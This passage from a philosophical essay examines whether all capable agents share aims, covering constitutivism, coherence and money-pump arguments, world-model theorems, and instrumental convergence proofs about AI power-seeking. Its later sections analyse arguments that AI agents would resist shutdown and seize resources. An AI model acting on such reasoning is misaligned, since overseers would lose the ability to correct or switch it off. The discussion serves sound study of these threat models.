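Calling the planner defective wouldn't by itself give it a reason to change, either. In the encyclopedia entry *Constitutivism, Moral*, Ferrero points out that we might have good reason to destroy a perfect knife if someone could use it to kill. We can't decide what to do with something just by knowing whether it is a good example of its kind. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but we need a further reason to sharpen it.

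### Making sense of oneself

Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding. Someone who forgets where she's going while walking down the street will usually stop until she remembers, because she has lost track of what she is doing. On Velleman's view, people tend to do what would make sense to them, given how they see themselves, and an action is behaviour guided by this tendency.

This is less demanding than it sounds. Ferrero reports that Velleman, in work up to 2004, described the aim as operating below the level of the person, so people needn't be aware of having it. Velleman also allows that agents can make sense of themselves in different ways. Some might understand their lives as a story, while others look for psychological causes, and the nature of agency doesn't favour either.

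Velleman also claims less about morality than Korsgaard does. In a discussion of Velleman's 2009 book *How We Get Along*, the philosopher Phil Clark says that Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality, which is a weaker claim than saying it requires morality. People who have to make sense to each other as well as to themselves may find it easier to be honest and predictable. But making sense to oneself doesn't require morality, since a burglar who thinks of himself as a burglar makes sense to himself when he breaks into a house.

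The planner probably has a detailed model of itself, because it has to predict what it will do tomorrow in order to plan today. But it keeps the model only to make paperclips, and it would delete any part that didn't help with that. So it has self-understanding without aiming at it. Velleman would most naturally say that it produces goal-directed behaviour that falls short of full action, and so isn't an agent in his sense. He can then still say that every agent aims at self-understanding, but the claim no longer covers a machine that could plan and carry out the dismantling of a city for its steel.

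### The shmagent

David Enoch attacked all such views in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose Korsgaard has proved that nobody counts as an agent without aiming to constitute themselves. Enoch imagines someone unmoved by this, who says in a speech reproduced by Ferrero, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." Perhaps he can't be an agent without the aim, but he asks why he should be one. "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent," he says. A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim, and its "shmactions" are very similar to actions.

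The argument behind the speech is roughly this:

1. The standards that make an activity what it is bind only those who have a reason to take part in it.
2. The standards themselves can't supply that reason. The rules of chess, for example, don't tell anyone to play chess.
3. So the standards of agency bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and this reason must come from somewhere else.
4. So what is constitutive of agency can't be the source of all norms.

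The argument applies to any aim the constitutivist proposes, because we can imagine someone who doesn't care about that aim. Ferrero adds that if the argument works, it also defeats any attempt to fall back on a wider activity that includes both agency and shmagency, because we could imagine someone indifferent to that activity too, and so on forever.

### Whether anyone can step outside agency

Ferrero thinks the comparison with chess fails for two reasons. First, every other activity is an exercise of agency, including playing chess, quitting chess and deciding whether to take it up. Second, questioning agency is also an exercise of agency. A chess player can step away from the board to consider whether chess is worth her time, but someone who asks whether she should be an agent is already weighing reasons, which Ferrero takes to be what agents distinctively do. People can stop being agents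 for a while, for instance by falling asleep, but someone who takes a sleeping pill in order to stop is acting for a reason when she takes it.

If the shmagent means his speech as a contribution to an argument, he's asking for reasons and giving them, so he isn't indifferent to agency. If he is indifferent, his speech is no more of a challenge than the same words recited by a parrot.

Enoch had considered this kind of reply. He suggested that even if nobody can leave the game of agency, the shmagent can still play it half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero answers that this makes sense for chess but not for agency. Someone who moves the pieces at gunpoint is only pretending to play chess, but pretending is itself something agents do, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

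Enoch can make his point without a real shmagent, though. He says in the 2006 paper, in a passage Ferrero quotes with approval, that a sceptical challenge is best understood as a paradox among our own commitments, which we'd have to solve even if no sceptic existed. Someone who is fully an agent can ask whether the aims she is stuck with give her any reason to act. Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) develops the comparison with scepticism about knowledge and considers how far the challenge, and the reply to it, depend on the particular constitutivist view. His central point is that an agent can be unable to avoid an aim and still have no reason to pursue it. For example, a person who can't stop counting stairs may have no reason to count them accurately.

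Ferrero would say that a compulsion is a bad comparison, because people can stand back from a compulsion and see it as alien to them, and standing back is itself an exercise of agency. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain how being unavoidable gives an aim authority. Ferrero accepts that his argument disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. He also allows that an agent who looked into the matter might find no reason to be an agent. Her position would be odd, because any step she took to stop being an agent would itself be done for a reason.

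Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to find a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could in principle give agents authoritative reasons without one. This is plausible, since a daughter may owe something to her parents without having had a reason to be their daughter. If so, the move to step 3 of Enoch's argument fails, because norms can bind people who had no reason to fall under them. Constitutivists still have to identify a feature of agency that does create reasons and show that every agent has it.

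Ferrero's defence helps the more ambitious constitutivists least here. He argues that agency is inescapable in a very general sense, as the ability to respond to reasons and to ask other people for theirs. He treats Korsgaard's self-constitution and Velleman's self-understanding as rival accounts of what this involves. If the shmagent means only that he doesn't care about constituting himself, then on Ferrero's reading he is proposing another account of agency. That seriously threatens Korsgaard's account but not constitutivism in general. Ferrero grants that the general concept may be too thin to yield substantive norms. Some critics accuse constitutivists of equivocating by using a thin notion to show that agency is inescapable and then deriving their norms from a richer kind of agency that is optional.

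The planner also raises a problem for Ferrero. He accepts that beings who are truly indifferent to agency's standards could exist, but sees no reason to expect them to behave much like agents, except by coincidence. Yet chess programs often pick the same move as a grandmaster, and not by coincidence, because both search for winning moves. Similarly, the planner would order much the same steel as a manager whose pay depended on the number of paperclips.

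Ferrero could say that the planner responds to reasons when it picks the plan that works. On this view it is an agent, but being an agent commits it only to choosing means it expects to be effective. He could instead insist that an agent must take part in asking for and giving reasons. The planner might then fail to be an agent, or it might learn to argue because arguing helps it buy steel. In that case it would have to understand what persuades its suppliers, but it wouldn't have to care about them.

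### Being bound by a norm and acting on it

Even if Gewirth is right that every agent ought to respect the freedom and well-being of others, it doesn't follow that every agent does. Someone who knows that their rent is 900 and their food bill is 300 is committed to a total of 1,200, but they may get the sum wrong, or get it right and overspend anyway. To predict what an agent will do, we'd also need to know that it has followed the argument and accepts the conclusion, and that the conclusion controls its behaviour.

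Kornai wants to use Gewirth's argument to guarantee that artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean machines at least as autonomous and rational as people, won't threaten human existence. He thinks that any such machine would act for purposes and reason about its actions, so the argument would apply to it whatever its utility function. He models this guarantee on Sylow's first theorem, a result in algebra which says that finite groups of certain sizes must contain smaller groups of certain sizes. No machine can build an exception to the theorem, however clever it is, and Kornai hopes to bind machines to ethical principles in the same way.

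He sets a standard for the guarantee of no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations. Engineers can't achieve this with physical locks, since physicists know most physical constants to only nine or ten digits. Mathematicians make mistakes too, so he proposes to turn Gewirth's argument into a proof that a computer can check. Formalising Sylow's theorem in this way took two people two weeks. Formalising a 255-page proof in group theory took a team of 15, many of them part-time, six years. Gewirth's argument fills 380 pages of ordinary prose, which is harder to formalise than mathematics.

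Kornai says his conclusion holds only if someone can formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. This is the weakest premise in the proposal, and checking by computer is unlikely to make it much stronger. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. If the move from needing freedom to having a right to it isn't valid, a programmer can make it valid by adding a premise that links the two, but the planner could then reject that premise.

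The comparison with Sylow's theorem also fails, because the theorem holds for a group whatever anyone believes or wants. A proof of Gewirth's principle would show at most that a machine can't consistently deny that people have rights, but the machine could still harm them.

Kornai recognises much of this. He writes that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild", and that people live with it all the time, as when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. He also worries that machines might accept the principle but not recognise humans as the sort of agent it protects, and notes that people have few qualms about poisoning termites.

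Kornai hopes that a further theorem would help, one showing that any system of reasoning that can prove more than a system containing Gewirth's argument must also prove that argument. Machines that accepted the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the others. But a machine could prove a principle without obeying it. When Kornai describes how one machine could control another by convincing it, he assumes that the second machine "puts overriding value on rationality". The planner places no such value on rationality. It avoids contradictions only when they would reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and a contradiction in its views about human rights might never do that.

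Kornai seems to go too far in saying that a flawless version of the argument would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to understand it. A machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal and still respect everyone's rights as limits on how it pursues that goal. A machine that ignored the argument would be irrational by Gewirth's standard, but like Parfit's man who ignores Tuesdays, it needn't be unintelligent.

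## Whether every capable agent must have consistent preferences and a model of its world

The planner can ignore Gewirth's argument about rights and still make as many paperclips, but it could not settle on a plan if its preferences were circular. It also could not make paperclips without some idea of how steel behaves. So perhaps every capable agent must have consistent preferences and an accurate model of its world, whatever it wants.

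Arbital's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The essay's proposed answer is that an agent whose choices don't fit the expected utility formula will sometimes work against itself. Testing this claim requires knowing which agents fit the formula.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked this out in the 1940s. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. There are four axioms:

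- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

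Independence means that someone who prefers Spain to Norway for a holiday should still prefer it if a coin toss will decide whether she stays home. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so terrible that no chance of it is small enough to accept. Most people seem to satisfy continuity even when death is one of the outcomes, since they'll accept the small risk of crossing a road to save a pound.

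According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

These numbers come from the agent's own preferences. Ana, for example, rated arriving at the airport early 10 and missing her flight 0. Her 7 for getting there just in time means she is indifferent between that and a gamble with a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of missing her flight. With one such number for each outcome, we can work out which she'd choose from any two of the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes.

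Ana needn't do this arithmetic herself, and the theorem doesn't tell her what to want.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that agents who violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Dan prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and would pay 10p each time to swap his drink for one he prefers. He starts with a cup of tea and £3.

1. He pays 10p to swap the tea for water.
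2. He pays 10p to swap the water for coffee.
3. He pays 10p to swap the coffee for tea.

Now he has the tea he started with and £2.70. After ten rounds he has the tea and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Dan can protect himself from this simple pump by thinking ahead, if he knows that only these three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the trading. He can see that if he takes the coffee he will go on to take the tea, and he prefers water to tea. So he stops at the water, having paid 10p for a drink he likes better than the one he started with. Philosophers have tried to strengthen the argument by designing pumps that work even on agents who know every offer in advance.

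### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

People who write about AI safety have used money pumps to predict how machines will behave. The inference goes roughly like this:

1. Unless an agent's preferences fit expected utility, it is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than some available alternative in a way it cares about, and better in no way it cares about.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents won't follow such strategies.
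3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will behave as expected utility maximisers.

Many of these writers say that "coherence theorems" prove step 1. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems they cite and finds that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that fit the formula, but it has nothing in it about losses. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same limitation, although it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

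Dutch book arguments do involve losses. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. But these arguments only restrict beliefs, so someone with flawless beliefs about the weather could still have Dan's preferences about drinks.

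The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that every capable agent must have consistent preferences and a model of its world. A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. The theorem shows that a policy maximises expected utility, for some set of probabilities that are all above zero, if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it assumes, rather than proves, that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

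### Agents that can't compare everything

Thornley mainly disputes the completeness axiom, which says that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. An agent offered two options has to pick one, but it can do so without having a preference or being indifferent.

Suppose you can have one of two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, and you don't mind which. You are indifferent between them, so adding a dollar to one would make you prefer it. Now suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and again you have no preference. Adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make you prefer it. Thornley calls this second kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

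Agents with gaps in their preferences can also lose money. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against any of your preferences, but you now have a dollar less.

But you didn't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that agents with gaps in their preferences should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album, because you had already turned down the egg and the dollar together. You never preferred the egg to the album, so by your own standards you lose nothing by refusing it.

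Thornley argues that this policy can never force you to choose something you like less than the alternative, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know what offers are coming, and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you turned down X, and the policy now rules out Y because Y is worse than X. That leaves only Z, which you like even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Every option at this stage is therefore worse than X, and you could have foreseen that and kept X.

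The proviso about knowing what's coming matters. Suppose Ella can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, but has to choose, and she picks Rome. The firm in Rome then collapses, and she can have the Paris job at lower pay or no job. Both are worse than the Paris job she turned down, so the policy rules out both. She should take the lower-paid job, and therefore needs a more flexible rule. Thornley would say that her loss comes from not knowing the future rather than from a defect in her preferences. That seems right, so her case is no argument for completeness either.

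### Replies and further doubts

The AI researcher Rohin Shah shares the doubts about completeness but thinks Thornley's title is wrong. His counterexample is a theorem he calls "fairly boring", about an agent that has a price for moving from any situation to any other. If no series of trades can take money from the agent and return it to where it began, its preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that avoiding circles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

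Shah and Thornley agree that the argument works only for agents whose preferences are already complete. Much of their remaining disagreement is about wording. Shah thinks that people who describe a theorem in English can't be expected to list every assumption, while Thornley thinks that completeness is too important and too doubtful to leave out.

Other defenders find completeness reasonable, and have asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful AI system that has gaps in its preferences and doesn't behave stupidly. This is a good challenge to anyone who predicts that future systems will have such gaps. It gives less support to the claim that every capable agent must have complete preferences, because that claim is false if a capable agent with gaps is possible.

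Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps defends completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but his arguments for the last three assume that the agent's preferences are complete, as Thornley points out.

The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the inference. Riley Harris, summarising Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, divides the case for using expected utility to predict AI behaviour into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

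On the second claim, Bales observes that nobody has a real money pump for continuity. Suppose a machine regards some catastrophe as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to avoid a 1% chance of it, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. The machine gets something it values for its penny each time, so it suffers no sure loss, even though paying to avoid so small a chance looks excessive.

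There is also a practical reason to doubt the first claim. A machine that would lose money only to someone who made it a very specific series of offers may never meet that person. Finding and removing the weakness takes effort that the machine or its designers might sensibly spend on something else. The third claim has a bigger problem, because without further restrictions everything counts as an expected utility maximiser.

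### A utility function for a rock

Shah argued in 2018 that we can't infer that a system is pursuing a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, sums up his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

The construction behind the first premise is simple. Let h be the history of everything the system has taken in and done so far, and let a be something it might do next. Then define:

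U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

If we assign a utility of 1 to staying put and 0 to everything else, a rock that stays where it is on a hillside gets the maximum utility at every moment. If the rock rolls down the hill after an earthquake, we assign a utility of 1 to rolling after a history that includes the earthquake.

A calculator works in the same way, and so does a broken one that shows 5 when someone types in 2 + 2:

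| Keys pressed | Number shown | Utility for the working calculator | Utility for the broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each calculator perfectly maximises its own utility function, but that function is only a copy of the calculator's table of inputs and outputs. We have to know what the calculator does before we can write the function down, so the function can't help us predict its behaviour.

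The construction needs a small change for systems that destroy themselves. A robot that walks off a cliff would score more points by turning aside, because it would survive to collect them. We can fix this by adding a rule that the robot gets no more points once it departs from its actual behavior.

On this approach, Dan is also an expected utility maximiser. We assign a utility of 1 to paying 10p for water when he has tea, 1 to paying for coffee when he has water, and so on. He then maximises his utility by repeating the same cycle of trades until his money runs out. If utility functions can be this strange, step 1 of the inference is true, but only because every agent counts as an expected utility maximiser.

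This is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps can't be an expected utility maximiser, because Thornley and Shah count different things as options. Thornley considers preferences between a fixed set of things, such as an egg and an album. Shah's construction describes behaviour and includes the whole history in the outcome, so having the album after turning down the egg is a different outcome from simply having the album.

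### Restricting what counts as an outcome

One way to give the claim content is to let utility depend only on how things end up. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this in a setting where every action has a fixed result and only the state of the world at some final time has value.

Under this restriction, Dan no longer counts as maximising a utility function. Suppose that all he can care about is which drink and how much money he has at the end of the day, and that he always prefers more money with the same drink. On Monday he chooses water and £2.90 over tea and £3. On Tuesday he chooses coffee and £2.90 over water and £3, and on Wednesday he chooses tea and £2.90 over coffee and £3. A utility function that fits these choices would have to rank water with £3 above tea with £3, tea with £3 above coffee with £3, and coffee with £3 above water with £3, which is impossible.

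The calculator passes, but only trivially. Suppose that only the number left on the screen matters. The calculator shows 4 rather than 5 when someone types in 2 + 2, and 5 rather than 4 when someone types in 2 + 3. If it is maximising anything, 4 and 5 must have the same utility, and the same is true of any other pair of numbers it can show. *A simple toy coherence theorem* treats this as the trivial case, because every way of behaving is optimal when every final state is equally valuable. So the calculator has no preference among the numbers it can show.

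However, we could include the keys pressed in the final state, and then the calculator would again qualify as preferring correct answers. The restriction works only if we decide which features of the world matter before we look at what the system does.

We also need a reason to think that an agent cares about how things end up. A person who keeps her promises whatever happens may care mainly about what she does. Someone in an online discussion of Shah's argument imagines a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care about the money, but they badly want the prices to show numbers they find funny. Anyone could easily profit from them, and they wouldn't mind. Another participant replies that the teenagers would soon run out of money, and that players who traded consistently would then set the prices.

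Defenders of the original inference argue similarly that if developers grade an AI system by its results, running in circles will usually earn it a bad grade, so training will tend to remove that behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah that the money-pump arguments describe a pressure towards goals, because an agent that already cares about some outcomes would get more of what it cares about by making its preferences consistent.

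This argument is plausible and probably matters more for predicting AI than the theorems do. But it depends on how people train machines and what competition those machines face. It gives many capable agents a reason to avoid circular preferences, though it doesn't show that their preferences must be complete or satisfy continuity.

### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume only that an agent is good at achieving many different goals. They don't assume that its preferences satisfy the axioms, and they note that the preferences of current AI agents don't.

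Researchers use "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that the world will move from one state to another if the agent takes a given action, with a limit on how wrong the estimate can be.

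Their theorem makes these assumptions about the world:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions available.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, although it may take many steps.
- The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they don't change over time.
- The agent can see the whole state.

A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can succeed either by fixing a machine or by finding an engineer and telling them it's broken. To choose well, the robot has to weigh how hard the repair is against how likely it is to find an engineer.

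The agent's policy is a rule that picks an action based on a goal and a history, without any randomness. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a sequence, and the failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the best possible chance.

The theorem says that when n is greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

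√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door half the time, and that δ is 0.1. The estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth if n is 101, and within about 0.75 points if n is 10,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must have an accurate model if it can manage long enough sequences. At n = 10,001, the estimate for such an agent is within about 2.2 points.

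The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, so a capable agent can still be badly wrong about them. With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, if the lever opens the door once in a thousand pulls, the error could be nearly five times the probability.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often the lever opens the door, and the true answer is 30%. We tell the robot to pull the lever 100 times, returning to it after each pull, and give it two ways to succeed. It can bet that the door will open at most r times or more than r times, and its actions show which bet it took.

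A good robot bets on more than 10 if r is 10, and on at most 50 if r is 50. As we raise r one step at a time, an ideal robot switches bets at around 30, and we can read the probability from the point where it switches. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, so we get a range for the probability. Richens and colleagues show how to do this for every state and action without looking inside the agent.

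Unlike Shah's construction, this theorem doesn't apply to everything. It doesn't cover a rock, which does the same thing whatever goal we give it and so fails at nearly every goal. The estimate also has to match how the world works. By contrast, Savage's theorem can be used to assign beliefs and wants to a machine that acts at random, even though it has learned nothing.

Richens and colleagues think an older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), is far weaker than its common reading, that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The theorem is that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as orderly as possible follows a fixed rule. That rule counts as a model by the theorem's definition, even if the controller does the same thing in every state.

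But an agent may not consult the model that we can read from its choices. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The information might be scattered through its habits, much as the simple vacuum cleaner's program led to clean floors without representing them.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Suppose two levers might open a door, and the agent gets only one pull. It needs to know which lever is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its policy gives no useful bounds on any transition probability.

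So an agent in the strict sense doesn't need a world model as the paper defines it. It can choose its actions because of the results it expects, and choose perfectly, with only a ranking of actions for each immediate goal.

They also tested their method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents with more training data could handle longer sequences of sub-goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the agents did well on average, and the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the sequences got longer. The result is encouraging, but even a simple video game has far more than 20 states.

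The theorem assumes the agent can see its whole world, which rules out most situations people care about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to worlds the agent sees only in part.

Even a perfect model of this kind may leave out causes. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together, and one triggers the other. An agent can predict both and achieve any goal involving them without knowing which is the trigger. If someone rewired the room, the agent would need to know. An earlier paper by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned about causes.

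However, needing the same knowledge isn't the same as sharing a value. Someone could know how often the motorway jams without wanting to know it for its own sake, or even caring about flights.

The theorem also covers only agents that can pursue many goals. A machine built to pursue one goal might succeed with a rule that happens to work for that goal, as a thermostat does. The planner has only one final goal, but it would have to find steel, build factories and keep them running, each a long task with many parts. If it can do all this in unfamiliar conditions, it probably has an extensive model of how its world works.

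## Whether survival, resources and stable goals are useful to every agent

The planner won't make many paperclips if somebody switches it off, takes away its steel or reprograms it to make something else. A machine that counts sand has much the same problem. So agents with completely different goals may still have reason to want the same means.

Philosophers made arguments of this kind long before they were applied to AI. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives several examples. On one common reading, Kant thought that people have reason to want a world in which others are willing to help, because anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever they are trying to do. John Rawls argued for his principles of justice partly from "primary goods", which rational people would want whatever their idea of a good life. Both arguments give people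 reasons to get along, but the same kind of argument applied to AI concludes that AI systems may have reasons to act against people.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, tendencies he called drives. Bostrom's list is similar: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers often treat all of these as forms of power.

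Bostrom wrote in 2012 that having survival, resources and stable goals would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Because his claim is about many agents rather than all, describing one agent with no reason to want these things doesn't refute it, as Sharadin points out. It does refute the stronger claim that every agent has reason to want them. Such agents are easy to describe, so it's more useful to ask how common they are and what makes them exceptions.

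### Counting outcomes

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose one of n other outcomes. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat its utilities for all n + 1 outcomes as independent random numbers from the same distribution, with no ties.

1. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite.
2. The agent can get n of them only by staying on.
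3. So the chance that it prefers to stay on is n/(n + 1).

That is 50% if staying on allows one other outcome, 90% if it allows nine, and 99% if it allows 99.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a game with the same structure. Each day an agent named Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, there is a one in ten chance that she prefers the first to the other nine and takes it.

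The count applies only if the agent can choose among the outcomes later. Suppose instead that staying on leads to one of nine outcomes at random. Sia then compares the utility of being off with the average utility of the nine outcomes. If the distribution of utilities is symmetric, that average is as likely to be higher as lower, so the chance that she prefers to stay on is 50%, and it would still be 50% with a million outcomes. Gallow proves this for any one-off choice between two acts, provided Sia's utilities are independent and symmetric around a common mean.

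### A theorem about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed the counting argument into a mathematical theorem in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a simplified version and criticises it.

In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward R(s) whenever it is in state s. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one today, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy collects from s onwards. The power of a state is then:

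Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power concerns what the agent can do next, not where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays off, so its power is the average of one random number, 0.5. An agent in a corridor that leads to two rooms, which can stay forever in whichever room it enters, will pick the better one. Its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, about 0.67. With nine rooms, its power is 0.9.

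To state the theorem, we need a way to compare the futures open to an agent. Let F(s) be the set of all futures available from s, each written as a list of how often the agent visits every state, with later visits discounted. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if, by swapping the names of some states, we can turn every future in F(s′) into one in F(s). Turner and colleagues prove two things:

- If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then Power(s, γ) ≥most Power(s′, γ).
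- Suppose the futures after act a contain a copy of those after act a′, and the agent has no other way to reach the states involved. Then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

The symbol "≥most" means roughly "at least as great in most cases". For any beliefs about the agent's rewards, if we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the left side is larger at least as often as the right side is.

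In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers slightly more freedom of movement, or switch off for good. Going right is better than going left in this sense, and both are better than switching off, because an agent that is off has only one future. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

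They didn't prove the conjecture, and Thorstad points out that they hardly argue for it. In their model, power is the ability to get whatever the agent wants, so an agent could seek it to save the whales.

### An agent that prefers to be off

Thorstad assigns the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) to the eight states in the example. Being off has the highest value, 3, so this agent switches itself off. If we shuffled the values at random, being off would get the 3 only one time in eight, but the agent acts on its actual values.

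He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, robbing her (−100), blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500). Three quarters of the ways to shuffle these numbers among the options would make a crime his favourite. That doesn't show that he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal, because nobody picked his values by shuffling.

This is a good objection to predicting what trained AI systems will do from the count alone. How reassuring it is depends on how well training shapes an AI's values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that, but the theorem doesn't cover it. His example is a counterexample to the universal claim whatever we think about training, because the agent is consistent, can plan, and has no use for survival.

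Gallow has an even simpler counterexample, an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence and which can do so immediately by flipping a switch. Survival is useless to this agent. If the switch were across town, survival would be useful temporarily, because the agent would have to survive the trip.

Thorstad also argues against the method of counting. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Only harmless things happen there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, its futures contain copies of the futures in both rooms, so by the theorem most agents would go to Dreamland.

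The earlier formula gives the same reversal. With one way to be off and nine other outcomes, an agent has a 10% chance of preferring to be off. If we split being off into 90 dreams, the agent has a 90 in 99 chance, or about 91%, of preferring one of the dreams.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, offering it to them would solve the problem of agents resisting shutdown. If clever agents would see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike, we can't treat different states as separate random draws, and the original count loses its support too.

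A defender should probably accept the second option and explain why the dreams are alike. Every dream leaves the outside world the same, so all 90 count as one outcome for an agent that cares about that world. Staying on lets the agent change the outside world in many ways, and these count separately. This answer is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

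### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea while dropping the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. His agents face a series of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. But he assumes that they maximise expected utility, which capable agents may not do.

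An agent is "random", in his sense, if its utilities come from a distribution that meets three conditions. It favours no outcome over any other, it rules out no utility function in advance, and there is no chance of an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then compares positions by the lotteries they make available, and defines four ways in which position A can give more power than position B:

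| Notion of power | A gives more power than B if | Given the choice, a random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each of them | certain to choose A (probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds once we rename the outcomes | at least as likely to choose A as B |
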